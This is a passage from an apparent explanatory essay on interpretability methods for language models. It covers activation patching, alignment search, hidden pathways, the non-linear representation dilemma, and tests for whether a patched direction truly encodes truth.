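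But none of this excludes a hidden pathway that starts at the line break. The control shows only that a disturbance one token later doesn't activate such a pathway, and a disturbance at the line break still might. Kumaran and colleagues also used cosine similarity and vector length to check that the altered activations stayed close to natural ones. Both are measured at the site of the intervention, and Liu and Chen found that more detailed measures of this sort could be worse than useless. Cosine similarity is especially uninformative here because about 95% of pairs of natural activations at these positions have a similarity of at least 0.997, so two activations could differ in everything that matters for confidence and still have a similarity close to 1.

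The swaps are more reassuring because they insert an entire activation from a real run, which avoids the unnatural mixture in the circle example. That activation can still be unnatural in combination with the rest of the target run. The interventions also concern the model's rating of an answer it has already given. Steering, patching and ablating at the position just before the answer did not affect the rating. Whatever is stored at the line break forms after the answer, so it can't have caused the answer.

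### When any algorithm fits any network

Hidden pathways are a problem even for a single direction. Allowing more flexible maps creates another. In principle, the new coordinates in alignment search don't have to be a rotation. They could be any reversible function of the activations, which would let researchers find variables that a network doesn't store along straight lines. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on these functions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly with any network, given five assumptions:

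1. the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are;
2. different inputs produce different activations at every layer;
3. at every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output;
4. the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers;
5. the network gives the right outputs for the task.

The theorem relies mainly on assumptions 2 and 3. Because each activation identifies its input, a sufficiently complicated map can look up what the algorithm would do with that input. Because every output can be produced by some activation, the map can then select one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The resulting match reflects the contents of the map rather than the network's own computation. The theorem therefore implies that a network could reach its verdicts from familiarity alone and still have a perfectly matching "truth" variable, provided its verdicts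 are right on the inputs considered.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. When the task was to compare two pairs, flexible maps achieved over 80% interchange accuracy on a small network with random weights. When it was to pick the right one of two names in a sentence, the maps reached 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models. On the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map was close to perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The scores for rotations rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, and came close to perfect only when it was fully trained.

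In practice, no map scored much above 50% for one algorithm, which copies the first object and works out everything else at the end. The maps for the name task also failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited set of examples or that it will work on new ones.

One response is to allow only linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that no one has found a causal variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear map. That gives the restriction some support, but Sutter and colleagues point out that it assumes a particular account of how networks store information. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so the maps may have learned part of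 the task themselves. And the restriction does not protect against hidden pathways, since Liu and Chen's searches used a single direction, which is the simplest linear map.

Geiger and colleagues instead accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map does give control over the output, but deny that every such match explains much. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with inputs that nobody has tried. This requirement can expose a memorised map, as the failure on new names shows. Huang and colleagues' finding that causally important features predict accuracy on altered prompts also supports the requirement.

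Generalisation is probably the better requirement, but it isn't enough on its own. Liu and Chen tested their interventions on prompts held out from training, and the planted pathways worked there too, so a hidden pathway can be as consistent as a genuine one. Geiger and colleagues also say that researchers rarely want to explain one narrowly defined behaviour of one model, but asking why a model gave a particular answer comes close to that. Predicting other answers is good evidence about whether a feature tracks the truth, but weaker evidence that the patched variable produced this answer.

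### Patching a truth variable

To search for a truth variable in this way, a researcher might use an algorithm that first decides whether a statement is true and then outputs "true" or "false". Each swap between a true statement and a false one would then aim to produce the source statement's answer. Gradient descent would find a direction that controls the answer, but a direction that merely promotes the word "true" could do that perfectly. To check whether the direction represents truth instead, the researcher could keep it fixed and ask whether the statement is false. The same swap should now turn "no" into "yes" if the direction represents truth, but not if it only promotes the word "true".

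Negated statements can separate truth from word association in interventions, as they do for probes. Suppose the target is "Rome is in Italy" and the source is "Paris is not in France". Swapping in the source's value of a variable should change the verdict on Rome to "false" if the variable tracks truth, but leave it at "true" if the variable tracks word association.

Neither test excludes a dormant route, but the way researchers choose the direction can make one less likely. Marks and Tegmark's difference in means, for example, doesn't depend on the output. A dormant direction has the same activity on true and false statements, so it contributes nothing to that difference. In the three-unit network, the method would find (1, 0, 1)/√2, and patching along it copies unit 3. Alignment search doesn't exclude dormant directions in this way. Adding the difference in means to a statement can still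 activate a hidden unit, as in the example with classes A and B, so the test with limits on later neurons would be worth running. Liu and Chen did not apply that test to truth directions.

Copying the whole activation from a real statement lowers the risk further, because the model has actually produced that activation. But the copy also carries over the city, the country, the grammar and everything else encoded from the source statement. A narrower patch can isolate truth from these properties, but it may create an activation that no statement would produce.
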